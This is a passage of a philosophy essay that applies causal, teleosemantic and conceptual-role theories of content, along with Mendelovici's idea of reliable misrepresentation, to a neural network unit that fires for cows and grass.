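Grass often triggers the unit without a cow. But adding a cow raises the unit's response rate by about 39 percentage points, with or without grass, while adding grass raises it by about 59 points, with or without a cow. If the unit responded only to grass, adding a cow would not change the rate. People also respond to a cue without its object when they report a sofa in a living room that has none, so an occasional false alarm isn't decisive. It would be stronger evidence against a concept if adding the object made no difference.

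In both models that Vilas and colleagues tested, removing the background changed the internal state at the object's position less, on average, in cases where the model named the object correctly. The difference remained after they controlled for the object's size. The models may have done better when they depended less on the surroundings, but distinctive objects might also be both easier to name and less affected by the background.

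### Can a system be wrong in the same way every time?

Jones made one mistake on one night, whereas a network might overlook nearly every cow on a beach. The philosopher Angela Mendelovici argues that a representation could be wrong in the same way every time, which she calls reliable misrepresentation. If she is right, the network's errors could be regular without reflecting a different concept.

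Some philosophers think, for example, that physical objects don't have the colors they appear to have. If they are right, everyone who sees a ripe tomato as red is mistaken in the same way every time. Someone who disagrees with them can still think that a theory of content shouldn't rule out their view in advance.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists reliable misrepresentation among the general objections to causal theories. If some property of tomatoes' surfaces reliably causes the experience of red, a causal theorist will naturally say that the experience represents that property, and so is correct. The usual ways of allowing for error don't help, because they all start from cases where the state is caused by what it represents. When misrepresentation is reliable, there are no such cases, even in good light or during learning, so the errors can't be explained as depending on correct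 cases.

A causal theorist could reply that we see a real property of tomatoes and are only mistaken about its nature, much as someone can refer to arthritis while having false beliefs about it. The reply is plausible for color, but it means rejecting the example instead of explaining how reliable misrepresentation is possible.

Teleosemantics leaves more room for regular error. A state with the function of detecting cows could be wrong most of the time today, if training preserved it because it had detected cows. But the theory has more trouble with a state that has never been right, unless a false representation can be useful. Perhaps it can, since seeing tomatoes as red would help people find ripe ones even if nothing were really red.

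The objection is harder to apply to a simple image classifier. Suppose every picture labelled "cow" in its training showed a convincing plastic cow, and it never receives a picture of a real cow. One could say that the classifier is always wrong about cows, or that its state means *plastic cow* and is always right. If a person had seen only plastic cows, we could appeal to their belief that the animals in front of them gave milk and had once been calves. A classifier that only produces labels has no such beliefs, so the claim that it is always wrong needs other support, such as the labellers' intentions.

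Even so, the fact that a network errs regularly doesn't by itself show that its state has a different content. Someone who argues that a unit's meaning must include meadows because it reliably responds to them is assuming that reliable causes determine content. Mendelovici objects to this assumption. The unit in the earlier example isn't a full case of reliable misrepresentation, though, because a cow is present most of the times it fires.

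### Four verdicts on the same unit

The theories can give different answers about this unit even if everyone agrees on when it fires, and they depend on different further facts. On Dretske's theory, firing at an empty meadow would be a mistake even if the unit had come to mean *cow on grass*. Asymmetric dependence may give no answer, since cows and grass seem to affect this unit separately.

Conceptual role theory provides little basis for assigning content to a classifier's unit that leads only to a label, but more for a similar state in a vision-language model, which might lead to predictions about milk and calves.

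| Theory | Is it a mistake for the unit to fire at an empty meadow? | Further fact on which the verdict depends |
|---|---|---|
| Dretske's theory of 1981 | Yes, if only cows triggered the unit during learning; if anything else did, the unit doesn't mean *cow* | What triggered the unit during learning, and whether things that would have triggered it also count |
| Asymmetric dependence | Yes, if meadows trigger the unit only because cows do, and not the reverse; if the two effects are independent, there is no verdict | Whether each effect survives when an experimenter blocks the other |
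| Teleosemantics | Yes, if training preserved the unit for detecting cows; no, if its function is to respond to grass | Which response explains why training preserved the unit, and whether its function comes from what produces the state or from what uses it |
| Conceptual role | Yes, if the unit's links to other states are those of *cow* and its link to grass isn't part of its meaning; no, if its role fits grass | What else the unit leads the system to predict or infer, and which of those links determine meaning |
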